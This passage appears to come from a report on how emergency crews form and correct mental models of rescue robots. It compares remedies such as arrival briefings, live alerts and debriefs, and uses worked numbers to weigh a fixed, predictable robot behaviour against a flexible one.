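A notice or correction may not change what people believe. For *How It Works*, Tullio and colleagues (2007) interviewed eight office workers over six weeks about a system that predicted how interruptible their managers were. The workers gave up some mistaken ideas about what information the system used, but the structure of their mental models changed little.

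The feed experiment shows one way this can happen. More than 50 people described adding to their first theory when practice questions proved it wrong. One person started with the idea that the program ranked posts by date, then added replies and reposts after some wrong answers, and then perhaps political content. Some mixture of these parts will fit almost anything, so such a theory is hard to disprove but gives no clear prediction. Other people gave up their first theory when it failed.

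People's prior expectations also mattered. Among people whose program ignored likes, replies and views, 44 per cent still believed it used them. Firefighters may likewise expect a robot to search the way they do.

It can even be reasonable to keep a wrong belief after seeing evidence against it. Suppose a firefighter is 95 per cent sure that a robot stops when it loses its signal, then sees it drive off after the operator reports a lost link. Perhaps the link came back. If the firefighter thinks there was a 30 per cent chance of seeing this even if the belief is right, the belief should fall only to about 85 per cent:

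0.95 × 0.3 / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 0.85

(The sum assumes that a robot that doesn't stop would certainly drive off.)

If the instructor first switches off the operator's radio and shows the firefighter that it is off, the chance of the innocent explanation drops from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, and the firefighter's confidence in the belief falls to about 16 per cent. A demonstration meant to correct a belief therefore has to rule out other explanations for what the firefighter sees, and one that does so can change the belief more than several ambiguous ones.

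Instructors should also make trainees write down a precise prediction beforehand. Someone who wrote "it will stop within two metres" can't easily claim afterwards to have expected something else. This matters most for people who feel sure of themselves. The nursing staff felt sure after their tutorial, even about features it hadn't covered.

Teaching the right model first is easier still. Kulesza and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, taught people how a music recommender chose songs and found that they could quickly build sound mental models of it. A fire service should therefore hold the first briefing before crews start working beside a robot and forming their own theories about it.

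### Choosing a remedy

The remedies suit different failures, and only some of them reach people who have had no training.

| Remedy | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short refreshers | Forgetting | People miss them, and they can reinforce a rule that is out of date |
| Change notices | Software updates | They may not reach neighbouring departments |
| Briefing on arrival | New members, visiting crews and rules people have forgotten | Somebody at the scene has to know the robot |
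| Sparse live alerts | Unexpected events during the mission | They need a working link, and the robot has to detect the problem |
| Debriefs | Wrong beliefs that have lasted | They come too late for the current call |
| Predictable design | Complicated rules and people without training | The robot may do its main job less well |

A briefing on arrival can take about fifteen seconds. For the apartment block, the operator might say, "The robot is on the second floor. If it loses its signal, it will come back down the east stairs, so keep them clear. The red button on its back stops it." The crew doesn't have to remember this for six months. A briefing like this is probably the best remedy for a volunteer crew from the next town. The operator has far more to know and still needs earlier training, and a briefing doesn't help the first crew if they arrive before the operator.

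Live alerts should cover only what the crew couldn't have predicted, because reading them takes attention. The robot should report, for example, that the stairs are blocked and it is leaving by the west side instead. But it can't report a fault it doesn't detect, like the motor fault in Brisbane.

Debriefs are useful because the crew has just seen what the robot did. The leader can ask each person what they expected when the robot surprised them, then compare the answers with the robot's records. The crew also has to record what it learned for the next shift, as the incomplete Lion Air log shows.

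### Robots designed to be predictable

Designers could also make robots behave as people would expect without training, even if that isn't always best for the task. A simple rule takes less time to teach and is easier to include in a briefing on arrival. If it matches what most people would guess, it also helps a paramedic who has never heard of the robot.

This doesn't always make the robot worse. Popowski and colleagues argue that developers can keep a complicated program and build it around an idea that people already share. Bansal and colleagues found that the first steps towards compatible updates barely reduced accuracy. But both sets of evidence come from software that makes decisions on a screen, not from robots moving through a building.

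Where predictability does have a cost, a fire service can compare it with the harm it prevents. After losing its signal, the robot in the apartment block carries on searching because that scores 2 points, while driving out scores −4. A robot that always drove out would therefore give up 6 points each time. Suppose the crew wrongly predicts the flexible robot 40 per cent of the time and the fixed one 5 per cent of the time. The fixed rule is then worth having if a wrong prediction does more than

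6 / (0.40 − 0.05) ≈ 17 points of harm

That is less than the value of searching two rooms, and this robot's designers count a trapped robot as a loss of 100 points. On these numbers, the robot should always drive out.

But the robot's 10 points per room may be far too low if survivors are likely to be inside. At 100 points per room, driving out would give up 186 points instead of 6, and a wrong prediction would have to do about 530 points of harm to justify the fixed rule. Making the robot predictable may then harm the people under the rubble, who have no say in the design.

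A robot can be predictable but unhelpful, like a driverless taxi that always freezes outside a fire station. People may also expect different behavior from the same robot. A firefighter may expect it to get out of the way of a hose, while its operator expects it to stand still until it receives a command. Whichever behavior the designer chooses, someone will need to tell the person who expected the other.

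A fixed rule can also fail in a situation its designer didn't foresee. "Always drive out the way you came in" is easy to remember but dangerous if the ceiling has started to fall along that route. A more flexible robot might choose another way out, but that route could be worse.

So a designer should probably fix in advance only the behaviour that people have to act on without asking: what the robot does when it loses contact, how it moves near people, and when it hands back control. The robot can choose its own search route in an empty building, where a wrong prediction seldom hurts anyone. The apartment-block robot, for example, could search the rooms in any order but would always leave by the east stairs. The crew would keep those stairs clear, and the operator would still have to tell the crew what the robot does if it finds the stairs blocked.
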